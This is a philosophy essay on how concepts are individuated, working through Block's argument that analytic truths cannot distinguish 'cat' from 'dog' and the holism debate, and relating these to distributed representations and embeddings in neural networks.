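# Can a few analytic truths, or many weak regularities, tell concepts apart in neural networks?

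## What does it take to tell one concept from another?

In the philosophy of mind, a concept is what a thinker uses to think about a kind of thing. Someone with a concept of cats can wonder whether a cat is in the garden, or conclude from a scratched sofa that a cat lives in the house. To individuate a concept is to settle what makes it that concept, and so when it differs from another and when two thinkers share it. Philosophers have mostly argued about this for people and their languages. The same problem arises for artificial neural networks, computer systems in which many simple units pass numbers to one another, because they have internal states that seem to stand for cats, dogs and much else.

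The philosopher Ned Block raised the difficulty about cats and dogs in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). He examined the idea that a concept gets its identity from the inferences a thinker draws with it, and noticed that if only inferences true by definition count, "cat" and "dog" have the same meaning. Neural networks tell the two apart without definitions. They rely on many weak regularities, which are contingent associations, such as "cats tend to purr", that have exceptions and carry little information alone. Telling concepts apart involves several tasks, and whether weak regularities are enough where definitions were not depends on the task.

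### Four demands

Take Maya, who keeps a cat, and her neighbour Tom, who keeps a dog. Both of them can think about both animals. Anyone who wants a theory of concepts has to account for four things here:

- Difference within one system. Maya's concept of cats and her concept of dogs are two concepts, and something makes them two.
- Sameness between systems. Maya and Tom share a concept of cats, or come near enough to sharing one that they can disagree about cats and not just talk past each other.
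- Sameness over time. Maya had a concept of cats at six and has it still, though she has changed her mind about cats more than once.
- A line between the concept and mere beliefs about its object. Maya believes that cats are animals and also that cats dislike her uncle. The belief about the uncle is surely collateral information, meaning a belief about cats that is no part of the concept of a cat.

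A theory can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The requirements are easy to confuse because everyday concepts seem to meet all of them at once.

Suppose one animal shelter files every cat under 17 and every dog under 42, while a second files cats under 42 and dogs under 17. Each shelter always tells cats from dogs, but someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which code in one shelter corresponds to which in the other, and someone who paired the codes by number would get every animal wrong. Matching by word can fail in the same way. Block imagines moving to a place whose dialect swaps the meanings of "chase" and "chair". A newcomer who spoke the new dialect but still thought in the old one would say "chair" to express a thought about trying to catch something.

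The opposite failure occurs in an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Some people know exactly the same things about elms as they do about beeches, apart from the names. Comparing what two such people know would show that their concepts of elms match perfectly, but it would also fail to distinguish either person's concept of elms from her concept of beeches.

Keeping a concept over time is also different from sharing one with another thinker. Suppose every new belief about cats produced a new concept of cats. Twins who learned the same facts on the same days would then share a concept at every moment, but their concept would change with each new belief. That would be strange, and Block's encyclopedia entry *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives a case that shows why. Someone accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. She thinks she has changed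 her mind about a single claim. If rejecting the sentence changed its meaning, she now rejects a different claim from the one she accepted, and it is hard to see how she could have reasoned from one to the other.

Block uses tigers to illustrate the problem of separating concepts from beliefs. Suppose one person would infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and another would not. Do they have different concepts, or the same concept and different beliefs? The same question arises if they disagree about inferring "animal" from "tiger". Most people feel that the disagreement about "animal" is more fundamental, but that feeling doesn't give us a criterion for separating concept from belief. Measuring overlap doesn't give us one either. Two people might agree on 95 of 100 claims about tigers, enough to count as sharing a concept on any relaxed standard, but that figure wouldn't show which of the 100 claims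 belong to the concept.

### Meaning as a role in thought

Block defends conceptual role semantics, the view that a representation's meaning is its role in inference, perception and decision. It grew out of the older idea that a word's meaning is its use in communication. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, explains that the newer view also covers the use of symbols inside a brain or a computer, and that it counts both what a thought led to and what it would have led to in other circumstances.

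In the 1986 paper, Block writes sentences of thought in capitals and considers what would make the arrow in FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL mean "if … then". The answer is a pattern of causes and effects. When the whole formula interacts with the thought FELIX IS A CAT, the thinker tends to add FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. When it interacts with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, she tends to hold back FELIX IS A CAT and add its denial. When she wonders IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?, she tends to start searching for FELIX IS A CAT. On this view, the arrow is a conditional because of this pattern, not because of its shape.

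Words get their meaning in a similar but less direct way. Sentences have roles in inductive and deductive inference, and a word's role is whatever it contributes to the roles of the sentences that contain it. For example, the inference from "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal" is part of the role of CAT. So are the step from glimpsing whiskers to thinking that a cat is near, and the step from that thought to shutting the birdcage.

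Some of a thought's effects have nothing to do with its meaning, as when happy thoughts help the immune system, if they do. A thought's conceptual role therefore includes only the causes and effects that bear on inference, decision and the like. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the part of their total causal role that bears on human dining. If Tom takes longer than Maya to get from one thought to the next, that alone is no reason to say he means something different.

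The view is most convincing for logical words. Someone who readily infers "p and q" from "p" and "q", and "p" from "p and q", seems to grasp the whole meaning of "and". The view also fits the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics. Block notes that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because these words have no definitions in terms the students already understand. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Piantadosi and Hill appealed to the view in 2022 to argue that at least some of what language models produce has meaning.

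"Cat" is a harder case than "and". It refers to things in the world, and a normal adult's CAT has an enormous number of connections, so the theory needs a way to determine which of them matter. Block calls the identity and difference of conceptual roles the crucial question for the theory and does not claim to have answered it. Twelve years later, Block still described the approach, in an encyclopedia entry on conceptual role, as more of a framework than a theory, with no agreement among its supporters about which causal interactions count.

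### How many links count?

Philosophers disagree about how many of a concept's links to other concepts determine its content. According to atomism, none do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a version in which a concept's content is just what it refers to. Maya's "cat" is about cats because it stands in the right relation to cats, whatever else she believes. Block reports that Fodor accepted the consequence that a mind could have exactly one belief. Holism is the opposite view, that a concept's content depends on all, or nearly all, of its links to other concepts. Molecularism is the intermediate view that a small set of links fixes the content, and people with very different beliefs can share that set. A molecularist might hold that "chase" means *try to catch*, and that "bachelor" means *man who has never married*.

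Conceptual role semantics rules out atomism but leaves molecularism and holism open, and molecularism looks preferable. If Maya and Tom both have the right small set of links for "cat", they share the concept however much they disagree about the animals. Maya keeps her concept as long as she keeps that set. The set also separates concept from belief, since anything outside it is collateral information. A molecularist still has to find a set for "cat" that differs from the set for "dog", and give a principled reason for including those links and not others.

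### Truth by meaning

The traditional approach is to choose the analytic links. An analytic truth is a sentence that is supposedly true by virtue of meaning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example "Pediatricians are doctors". It contrasts this with "Pediatricians are rich", which is synthetic because its truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have. If someone insisted that some pediatricians are not doctors, listeners would wonder what she meant by "pediatrician". Applied to concepts, the proposal is that the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" helps fix the meaning of "bachelor", while the inference from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment" does not.

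Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, doubted that anyone had explained the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. He was less troubled by logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". But "No bachelor is married" becomes a logical truth only when someone replaces "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", and synonymy needs explaining as much as analyticity does. Dictionaries do not explain it, because a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that the two were already synonymous. Defining analytic sentences as those with self-contradictory denials does not help either, since "self-contradictory", in the broad sense required here, is no clearer than "analytic". Quine instead pictured beliefs as a web. The more central beliefs are harder to give up, but experience could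 in principle lead people to give up any of them. Putnam later suggested that people might have to give up even "Cats are animals" if cats turned out to be robots controlled by Martians.

Grice and Strawson, two Oxford philosophers, replied that a distinction so many people draw so readily is unlikely to have no basis at all. Centrality in the web of belief also seems to be the wrong explanation for the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "There have been black dogs" is about as secure as any belief could be, yet nobody thinks it true by definition. "A fortnight is two weeks" is trivial, but it looks like a clear case of a truth by definition. The problem about "cat" and "dog" would remain even if the distinction were sound, because it concerns how few analytic truths there are about cats.

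### Inside the head and outside it

We can tell "cat" from "dog" without using any inferences, because "cat" refers to cats, "dog" refers to dogs, and these are different animals. Block accepts this, and reference is one of the two factors in his 1986 theory. The reason for the other factor comes from a thought experiment by Putnam.

Twin Earth is a planet exactly like Earth, except that the stuff in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. Maya has a duplicate there who is internally identical to her. Maya's word "water" refers to H2O, while her twin's refers to XYZ. What a word refers to therefore depends on more than what is inside the speaker's head. Narrow content is the part of content that depends only on what is inside the thinker, so Maya and her twin must share it.

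The main reason to keep a notion of content that ignores the world is that it helps explain what people do. In Block's version of the story, a man and his twin each notice that their trousers are on fire and that they are standing beside a pool of what they call "water". Both jump in. It would be odd to give the two jumps unrelated explanations just because the pools differ chemically. Thoughts can also differ when reference is the same. Superman is Clark Kent, so "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" attribute the same property to the same man, but many people in the story believe the first sentence and reject the second. Reference alone can't distinguish their concept of Superman from their concept of Clark Kent.

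A two-factor theory combines a concept's role within the thinker with its relation to things outside. The internal role separates "Superman" from "Clark Kent", and reference separates "water" on Earth from "water" on Twin Earth. Narrow content and a thinker's surroundings together determine what she refers to, much as the rule for "I" picks out a different person depending on who says it. Reference also helps explain how different thinkers can share a concept. Helen Keller, blind and deaf from an early age, lacked the sights and sounds that normally shape a person's concept of water, but she could share the concept with a sighted person at least in the sense that both concepts were of water.

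The internal factor still has to account for narrow content. In a pure conceptual role theory, role must determine narrow content completely, so if "cat" and "dog" have different narrow contents, their roles inside the head must differ. The problem of the missing analytic truths applies to this requirement.

Many philosophers think that most or all content in the ordinary sense is broad, so defenders of narrow content have had to define it and argue that it exists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains. Fodor once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction". He argued that taking the colour away from redness does not leave a colourless redness, so we shouldn't expect taking the world away from meaning to leave something meaningful. Block answered that the internal factor need not be a kind of meaning, as long as it helps to determine meaning and a full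 theory has to include it. This seems fair, though it makes the internal factor more modest than the word "concept" might suggest.

Another case makes it harder to say when a concept stays the same over time. Twins grow up in two communities that use the word "grug", in one for beer and in the other for whiskey. At ten the twins know nothing that reflects the difference, and they are internally alike, so their "grug"s have the same narrow content. By twelve each has learned what everyone around them knows about grug, and according to Block their narrow contents now differ. If so, ordinary learning has changed at least one twin's concept, since the two had the same content at ten. The philosopher Michael Devitt has contested the argument, though it relies on unusually few premises.

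### Patterns in place of single units

The simplest way for a network to store things like cats and dogs is to use one unit for each, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation. Like the shelters' filing codes, this scheme keeps the two distinct, but nothing about a single unit shows which unit in another network is its counterpart.

In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. The patterns for cat and dog can therefore overlap without being the same. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. It stores this fact by slightly adjusting many connections, which changes the effects of the chimpanzee pattern. Because the gorilla pattern is similar, the network also becomes somewhat more likely to infer that gorillas like onions.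 In a local scheme, where each item has its own unit, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't change the gorilla unit's, so the designer must add another process to generalize from chimpanzees to gorillas.

The network can correct this generalization without being given a definition of a chimpanzee. Hinton and colleagues suppose that part of the pattern is common to all apes and part is specific to each kind. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, corrections weaken the link between onions and the common part, and the taste for onions ends up linked to the part specific to chimpanzees.

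In language models the patterns are embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network uses to represent a word or other item. The numbers serve as coordinates in a space, and training on large amounts of text places words of similar meaning close together. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the step from Word2vec, an early network that typically gave each word in its vocabulary a list of about 300 numbers, to the transformers behind current chatbots. A transformer starts with one embedding for the word "cat" and then computes a separate one for each occurrence, so "cat" in a sentence about kittens and "cat" in "cat burglar" end up in different places. The recognizable concepts in these models are mostly patterns across many units, and very rarely correspond to single units.

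The word "sparse" has two unrelated uses in this area. The analytic truths about cats are sparse, meaning there are few of them. In work on networks, the word describes activity. Grindrod explains that a sparse auto-encoder is a second network that researchers train to reproduce the activity inside a language model. It has tens of thousands or even millions of units, of which only a few may be active at a time. A network could have very sparse activity and still encode a vast number of regularities about cats.

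## Why can analytic truths not separate "cat" from "dog"?

In his 1986 paper, Block asks where the concept of a tiger ends and beliefs about tigers begin. He argues that conceptual role semantics cannot draw this line by assigning the analytic inferences to the concept and all the others to belief. If only the "putatively analytic" inferences define "cat", then the inference from "cat" to "is probably capable of purring" does not help define it, and "cat" has the same meaning as "dog".

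In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A word's conceptual role completely determines its narrow meaning.
2. Only analytic inferences belong to a word's conceptual role.
3. Every analytic inference involving "cat" has a counterpart involving "dog", and the reverse.
4. So "cat" and "dog" have the same conceptual role (from 2 and 3).
5. So "cat" and "dog" have the same narrow meaning (from 1 and 4).
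6. But "cat" and "dog" differ in narrow meaning.

Anyone who accepts step 6 has to reject one of the first three premises. Block keeps premise 1 because he is defending conceptual role semantics, and he considers premise 3 obvious, so he rejects premise 2. His argument therefore advises other defenders of the theory on how not to develop it. He guesses that the theory should replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity in meaning. An opponent could use the same argument to reject premise 1 instead.

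Block's argument doesn't depend on Quine's complaint that nobody had explained analyticity. The word "putatively" leaves open whether there are any analytic truths, and a reader who thinks Quine was wrong still has to deal with premise 3. Earlier in the paper, Block suggests that cognitive science might be able to talk about sameness of meaning without facing Quine's doubts, if its notion of meaning doesn't commit it to truths of meaning.

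### What is true of cats by definition?

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, but Block gives no list of inferences to support it. Such a list could easily start with these: cats are animals, and so are living things and take up space; cats are not dogs; a kitten is a young cat. Whether "mammal" goes on the list hardly matters, since dogs are mammals too.

The four legs, fur, whiskers and retractable claws that a dictionary might add to the list describe normal cats, not every cat. A cat that has lost a leg is still a cat, and some breeds have almost no fur. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) makes the same point about other kinds, noting that a three-legged tiger is still a tiger and a lemon that stays green because of some abnormality is still a lemon. The inference from "cat" to "has four legs" is therefore likely but not guaranteed, so it comes off the list of analytic truths,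 as purring did.

Now replace the words that are special to cats with letters:

- Every X is an animal.
- No X is a Y.
- A Z is a young X.

All three lines are true by definition whether X, Y and Z are "cat", "dog" and "kitten" or "dog", "cat" and "puppy". Someone who had only the lines with letters could not tell whether X was "cat" or "dog".

Philosophers have found a similar shortage of analytic truths for colours. "Red" entails "coloured", but it is hard to think of anything else an analysis of "red" could include except red itself, a problem raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, an analysis of "cat" can start with "animal", but only "of the cat kind" would complete it.

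### Swaps that leave everything in place

The exercise with letters has a general form. A role-preserving swap is an exchange of terms that leaves every relation counted as meaning-fixing unchanged. More exactly, let π be a rule that assigns each word in a vocabulary a word from the same vocabulary, using every word once. For any sentence A, let π(A) be the sentence that results from replacing each word of A by its assigned word. Then π is role-preserving if, for all sentences A and B,

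the inference from A to B is meaning-fixing exactly when the inference from π(A) to π(B) is.

Mathematicians call such a rule an automorphism. If an automorphism maps "cat" to "dog", then any description of the pattern of meaning-fixing inferences that is true of "cat" is also true of "dog", as long as the description doesn't mention particular words.

A standard example from arithmetic is the number i, a square root of −1. Its negative, −i, is also a square root of −1, because the two minus signs in (−i)² cancel. Every complex number has the form a + bi, where a and b are real numbers, and exchanging i with −i turns a + bi into a − bi. All the facts about addition and multiplication remain true after this exchange. For example, (2 + i)(3 + i) = 5 + 5i becomes (2 − i)(3 − i) = 5 − 5i, which is also correct. So if i solves an equation whose coefficients are real numbers, −i solves it too.

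But i and −i are different numbers, because their difference, 2i, is not zero. Nothing in arithmetic determines which one is i. The truths of arithmetic are enough to distinguish 1 from −1, however, because swapping them turns the truth 1 × 1 = 1 into (−1) × (−1) = −1, which is false.

Mathematicians usually draw i above the horizontal axis and −i below it. Someone who already knows which way is up can use this convention to tell the two apart, but someone who has only the equations can't.

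If only analytic inferences count, "cat" and "dog" are like i and −i, in that swapping them leaves all those inferences intact. A thinker could still have two words and keep them apart, but the words would have the same meaning in the sense that nothing in their roles would make one of them the word for cats.

### "Cats are not dogs"

One reply is that "cat" and "dog" can't have the same role, because "is a cat" entails "is not a dog" and "is a dog" doesn't. Block says this would give at best sameness of meaning within one person, not between people, citing a 1978 paper by the philosopher Hartry Field.

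A definition Field had published a year earlier helps show why. As Block describes it, two sentences have the same conceptual role for a person if and only if they are equally probable given any further sentence. Maya's sentences "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is a dog" differ in role because, given "Felix is not a cat", the first has probability zero, while the second may well be likely. "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is a kitty" have the same role if Maya treats "cat" and "kitty" as interchangeable. So within Maya's head, the definition correctly separates synonyms from non-synonyms.

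Suppose Tom's thoughts involve two inner symbols, GUB and DAX, which stand for animals and exclude each other. To find out whether Maya's "cat" matches GUB, we would have to check whether the two have the same probabilities given the same further sentences. One of those sentences is "Felix is not a cat", and to find the same sentence in Tom's head, we must already know which of his symbols means *cat*. Guessing DAX fits as well as guessing GUB, because switching the guess only turns "cats are not dogs" into "dogs are not cats", which is the same exclusion.

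The exclusion is good evidence that Maya has two concepts, but like the shelters' filing codes, it doesn't help us match them to anyone else's.

### Primitive words

Block acknowledges that the philosopher Jerrold Katz's theory of meaning avoids the problem. In this theory, a word's meaning is a string of semantic markers, which stand for concepts such as *unmarried* and *animate*. *On Markerese* explains that a complete theory would have a finite stock of simple senses and a set of operations for building complex senses from them. "Cat" could then differ from "dog" because it is analytic that cats are feline and dogs are canine, where "feline" and "canine" are primitive (they have no definitions).

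A pure conceptual role theory can't do this. It has to explain the meaning of "feline", like that of any other word, through its role, and the analytic part of that role is little more than that whatever is feline is an animal and isn't canine. If we also swap "feline" with "canine" when we swap "cat" with "dog", "cats are feline" becomes "dogs are canine", which was already on the list.

Katz avoids this problem because in his theory a primitive has its meaning independently of the other words, but it isn't clear that he is entitled to such primitives. Putnam points out that if theorists may invent unanalysable properties whenever they need one, then every word has a definition, since a lemon is anything with the property of being a lemon. "Feline", as a primitive, looks rather like another name for the property of being a cat. Katz also held that the concepts behind his markers are innate.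 One of his examples uses *seal*, and Putnam replies that no theory of human evolution has all humans encountering seals. He concludes that Katz must have meant such markers to be analysed further into concepts that could be universal, and adds that nobody had done this. If someone did it for *feline*, they would again need to find analytic truths that are special to cats.

### Purring and barking

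Counting "cats purr" as part of the meaning of "cat", even though it isn't analytic, may seem enough to distinguish "cat" from "dog", since dogs don't purr.

Whether they do depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the list also contains the matching fact that dogs bark, and suppose that "purr" and "bark" get their meanings from their roles too. The table shows how some inferences about cats change when we swap "cat" with "dog", "kitten" with "puppy" and "purrs" with "barks" all at once.

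| Inference on the list | After the exchange | Also on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" to "animal" | "dog" to "animal" | Yes |
| "cat" to "not a dog" | "dog" to "not a cat" | Yes |
| "kitten" to "young cat" | "puppy" to "young dog" | Yes |
| "cat" to "purrs" | "dog" to "barks" | Yes |
| "purrs" to "makes a sound" | "barks" to "makes a sound" | Yes |
| "purrs" to "makes a quiet sound" | "barks" to "makes a quiet sound" | No |

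Without the last row, the swap works, and purring doesn't help separate "cat" from "dog". With that row, the swap fails because barks are loud, but only if "quiet" and "loud" aren't swapped too. Swapping them turns the last row into "barks" to "makes a loud sound", which is true. But it also turns "whispering is quiet" into "whispering is loud", which is false, so "whisper" has to be swapped with "shout".

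A family of words can swap places together in this way, and the family grows with each new fact. A word that already gets its meaning from somewhere else can stop the swap. If "purr" is fixed to a particular sound, then "cats purr" separates "cat" from "dog" immediately. An asymmetry in the beliefs can also stop it. Suppose Maya believes that cats climb trees, and none of her beliefs about dogs matches this one even after other words are swapped. Then her "cat" has a link that her "dog" lacks, and no swap can remove that difference, whatever "climb" and "tree" mean. A large enough collection of contingent beliefs will probably contain many such links, but the analytic truths about cats and dogs seem to contain none.

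### Looks and sounds

One way to fix the meaning of "purr" is to tie the word to a sensation. Block mentions theorists in cognitive science who sometimes seem to want words for sensations to be primitives, with a meaning given by "sensory content". All other words would get their meanings from their relations to these primitives and to one another. He calls this a mixed theory. It may be a good theory, but it gives up premise 1, because role no longer settles the meaning of every word.

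If a mixed theory keeps premise 2, it also needs an analytic link between "cat" and some sensation, which is hard to find. A cat is still a cat when it is silent, shaved, dyed or seen in the dark. A meaningful word for the sound of purring doesn't help if the inference from "cat" to that word isn't analytic.

However, Block's notion of conceptual role also includes perception, such as the step from seeing a cat to thinking that one is near. The inputs to such steps are physical events at the eyes and ears, which relabelling words cannot exchange, so these steps would separate "cat" from "dog". But counting them means giving up premise 2, since no one thinks it is true by definition that a certain pattern of light causes a certain thought. The argument therefore does not refute conceptual role semantics as a whole.

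The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a version of conceptual role semantics in which a role includes a thinker's dealings with the objects she sees and handles, so cats themselves would be part of what gives "cat" its meaning. Block's roles include only what happens within the thinker's body, because he wants them to account for narrow content. Harman's version doesn't include narrow content, so it can use the animals themselves to distinguish "cat" from "dog".

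### Which words are affected?

The argument does not apply to "and". If "and" is replaced with "or", the inference from "it is raining and it is cold" to "it is raining" becomes invalid, since "it is raining or it is cold" can be true on a cold, dry day. The few rules for "and" are analytic if anything is, and they are enough to distinguish it from "or". So a few analytic truths can separate two words, provided that swapping the words makes at least one of those truths false.

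Even when a word has a definition, analytic truths may not separate it from another word, because they may not separate the words in the two definitions. The definition of "bachelor" separates it from "pediatrician", but not necessarily from "spinster", in the old sense of a woman who has never married. If we exchange "bachelor" with "spinster", "man" with "woman" and "male" with "female", the two definitions change places. So analytic truths separate "bachelor" from "spinster" only if they separate "male" from "female". Similarly, "vixen" means a female fox and "lioness" means a female lion, so telling them apart depends on telling "fox" from "lion", which is the same problem as telling "cat" from "dog".

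Even so, few words have definitions as good as these. Putnam calls "bachelor" and "vixen" one-criterion concepts. On the traditional theory of meaning, a word abbreviates a list of necessary properties. Putnam estimates that this theory is right about perhaps three hundred words, though theorists had applied it to tens of thousands of general names.

The hardest words to define are those for natural kinds, which are classes like tigers, lemons and gold whose usual features have some deeper common explanation. Putnam tries to define "lemon" and fails. He first defines a lemon as anything yellow and tart with a certain kind of peel, but this leaves out green lemons. He then defines it as a member of a natural kind whose *normal* members are yellow and tart. But if normal lemons are blue and nobody has seen them, the lemons in the shops might be abnormal and would still be lemons. His third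 definition therefore also includes kinds whose normal members used to have these features, or whose normal members people once believed, or now wrongly believe, to have them.

Putnam calls the third definition "slightly crazy", but its worse fault is that it could count oranges as lemons. Suppose that long ago people knew no lemons but had come across a few freak oranges that looked and tasted exactly like lemons, and took them to be normal. Oranges would then belong to a kind whose normal members people once believed to be yellow and tart. The definition, which was meant to state what is true of lemons by meaning alone, would therefore make every orange alive today a lemon.

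Putnam himself suggests a short entry that labels "lemon" as a natural kind word and lists yellow peel and tart taste as associated characteristics. These characteristics aren't necessary, since an individual lemon can lack them. They distinguish lemons from oranges, but premise 2 excludes this kind of information.

### Robot cats

So far, "cats are animals" has looked like a secure item on the list for "cat". Putnam's *It Ain't Necessarily So* (1962) challenges it with an example in which the things we call cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thinks we would still call them cats, and rightly, because they would be cats. If so, we could discover that "cats are animals" is false, which would be odd if it were true by meaning alone.

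Katz replied that in such a case we would have discovered that there are no cats. We might say "cats have turned out to be robots", but this would be a deviant way of saying that the things we had been calling "cats" were robots. Putnam answered in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that Katz's explanation is all-purpose, since it could explain how people manage to say anything at all. He also thought Katz had called the wrong sentence deviant. "There are no cats in the world" would be natural if we found out that cats had been a collective hallucination, but strange if we found out that they were robots. This seems right, though it relies on a judgement about how people would talk in a situation nobody has been in.

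Putnam's explanation is that we know cats share some hidden structure but don't yet know enough to describe it, so it makes sense to use "cat" for whatever has that structure rather than for whatever fits a description. He extends the point to artefacts with an example from the philosopher Rogers Albritton. Pencils might turn out to be organisms that spawn and grow to full size, with nerves visible only under an electron microscope. Putnam even doubts that "pediatricians are doctors" is analytic, since pediatricians might turn out to be Martian spies.

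Premise 3 is easier to defend if Putnam is right that "cats are animals" is not analytic. The analytic role of "cat" may then match that of "lemon" as well as that of "dog". If there were no analytic truths at all, every word would have the same empty role, so anyone who accepts Quine's scepticism but keeps premise 2 would have to say that all words have the same narrow meaning.

Some philosophers influenced by Saul Kripke hold that cats are necessarily animals, meaning that every cat in every possible world is an animal. *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990), a doctoral dissertation, notes that this may not contradict Putnam, whose "might" concerns what we could find out. Putnam makes a similar distinction for pencils. If pencils are in fact artefacts, then *pencils* are not organisms in any possible world, but we don't know this just by knowing the word.

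A necessary truth of this sort can't explain what a word contributes to someone's reasoning if the truth plays no part in that reasoning. If having a certain hidden structure is necessary for being a cat, and dogs lack it, then a necessary truth holds of cats but not of dogs. But people used the word "cat" for centuries without any idea what that structure was. Such a truth belongs with reference, the other factor in Block's theory.

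### Are there more analytic truths than Block allows?

There may well be many analytic truths. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that nearly all descriptive work on meaning assumes connections between the meanings of words. He compares "John killed Bill, so Bill is dead" with "John killed Bill, so John is dead", and says that the language itself makes a qualitative difference between the two (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*). Rey (2014), in *Analytic, A Priori, False-and Maybe Non-Conceptual*, adds "If John brought Bill to the party, Bill went to the party" and finds such judgements remarkably robust.

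These connections can rule out swaps. For example, we can't exchange "kill" with "wake" and "dead" with "awake", even though "John killed Bill, so Bill is dead" has the same form as "John woke Bill, so Bill is awake". The swap would turn the truth "whoever is awake is alive" into "whoever is dead is alive", which is false. Analytic truths therefore distinguish "kill" from "wake", just as they distinguished "and" earlier.

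Separating "cat" from "dog" requires an analytic truth about cats that has no counterpart for dogs, and adding more of the usual sort won't provide one. "If someone killed the cat, the cat is dead" is true of dogs as well. English has no everyday word for male dogs alone to match "tomcat", but the phrase "male dog" is a counterpart if a swap may replace a word with a phrase. Even without that counterpart, it would be strange if people who had never heard the word "tomcat" meant something different by "cat" for that reason.

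Rey also answers the robot example by proposing that an analytic claim expresses a default instruction from the part of the mind responsible for language, and that scientific findings can override the instruction. "Cats are animals" could then be analytic and still turn out to be false. This would put "animal" back on the lists for both "cat" and "dog", so it would not separate the two words. To separate them, the defaults would have to include something specific to cats, such as that they purr, and something would also have to separate purring from barking. But a default that cats purr is hard to distinguish from the ordinary belief that they usually do, and premise 2 was supposed to keep that belief out of the meaning of "cat".

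## If every inference counts, can two people share a concept?

If analytic truths can't separate "cat" from "dog", we could instead count every inference a thinker draws. That would probably separate Maya's two concepts, as her belief that cats climb trees did. But it would also make it harder to say that Maya and Tom share a concept, or that Maya still has the same concept a year later.

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, illustrates the problem with an example about rattling snakes. Suppose Maya infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and Tom doesn't. If every inference counts, they mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". Maya accepts "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and Tom rejects it, yet they aren't disagreeing, because the sentence means something different to each of them. Nor do they agree when they both accept "Snakes have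 scales", since they mean different things by "snake". Changing one's mind is also puzzling, as it was with the sentence about Bernini.

Psychology has a similar problem. "The belief that one is in immediate danger causes a release of adrenalin" looks like a law about people in general, but if no two people share the concept of danger, there is no single belief for the law to be about.

### No sharp line

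The usual argument for holism has two premises. The first is that some of a word's inferences help fix its meaning. The second is that nobody has a principled way to separate those inferences from the rest, since Quine discredited the analytic/synthetic distinction. The conclusion is that all of the word's inferences help fix its meaning.

Block calls this argument fallacious. No principled number of hairs separates bald men from others, and a bald man can have some hair, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. He also points out that the argument threatens holism. If only analytic inferences can fix meaning, and no inference is analytic, then no inference fixes meaning, and holists, who count every inference, are as wrong as molecularists, who count a few.

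The comparison with baldness shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't identify which inferences the molecularist should count as part of a concept. Some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, while the inferences that most clearly belong to the meaning of "cat", such as the one to "animal", don't separate cats from dogs. The inferences that would separate them, such as the one to "probably purrs", are disputed cases.

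### Brown cows and rattling snakes

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, regard the puzzles about disagreement as familiar and think a determined holist might just accept them. They argue that compositionality raises a problem nobody could accept. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. It explains how people understand sentences they have never encountered, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John.

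Their example is about brown cows, and Block restates it with rattling snakes. Someone can believe that rattling snakes are dangerous while believing that most snakes are harmless and that most rattling things are too. The inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" then seems to come from that person's beliefs about rattling snakes, not from the meaning of "rattling" or of "snake". So the total role of the phrase isn't fixed by the roles of its words. If meanings are compositional, they therefore can't be total roles.

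Fodor and Lepore pose a dilemma for conceptual role semantics. If every inference counts toward meaning, then meaning isn't compositional. If only some count, a defender needs the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked, to pick them out. Analytic inferences are compositional, since "rattling snake" implies "animal" because "snake" does. But she can't explain analytic inferences as those guaranteed by meaning, because she is using them to explain meaning.

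They concede that compositionality by itself guarantees some analytic inferences, such as the one from "rattling snake" to "snake". But these depend on the structure of the phrase and don't settle whether the inference from "snake" to "animal" is analytic. There are also too few of them to tell many concepts apart. Block observes that these inferences would distinguish "brown" from "fake", since a brown cow is a cow and a fake cow isn't, but not "brown" from "blue".

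Block defends counting every inference. A word's role comes from the roles of the sentences that contain it, and "This is a rattling snake" contains "snake". The role of "snake" therefore includes the link to "dangerous if rattling", and the role of "rattling snake" does depend on the roles of its words.

Fodor and Lepore also raised their objection against Field's version of the theory, in which a sentence's role consists of its probabilities given other sentences. Suppose Maya thinks that 3% of snakes are dangerous, that 2% of rattling things are dangerous, and that 90% of rattling snakes are. Nobody could work out the 90% from the other two figures. Block replies that the role of "this snake is dangerous" includes the probability of that sentence given every other sentence, not just a single number. Given "this is rattling", the probability is 90%.

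The reply works, but it makes compositionality very easy to satisfy. Block notes that one could find the meaning of "Water floats ships" by searching the entry for "water" until that sentence turned up. An entry that already covers every sentence with "water" in it doesn't explain how a person with a finite memory understands a new one. Block agrees that this needs explaining, but he leaves it to psychology rather than the theory of meaning. Holism is therefore consistent with compositionality, but without the explanation that made compositionality attractive.

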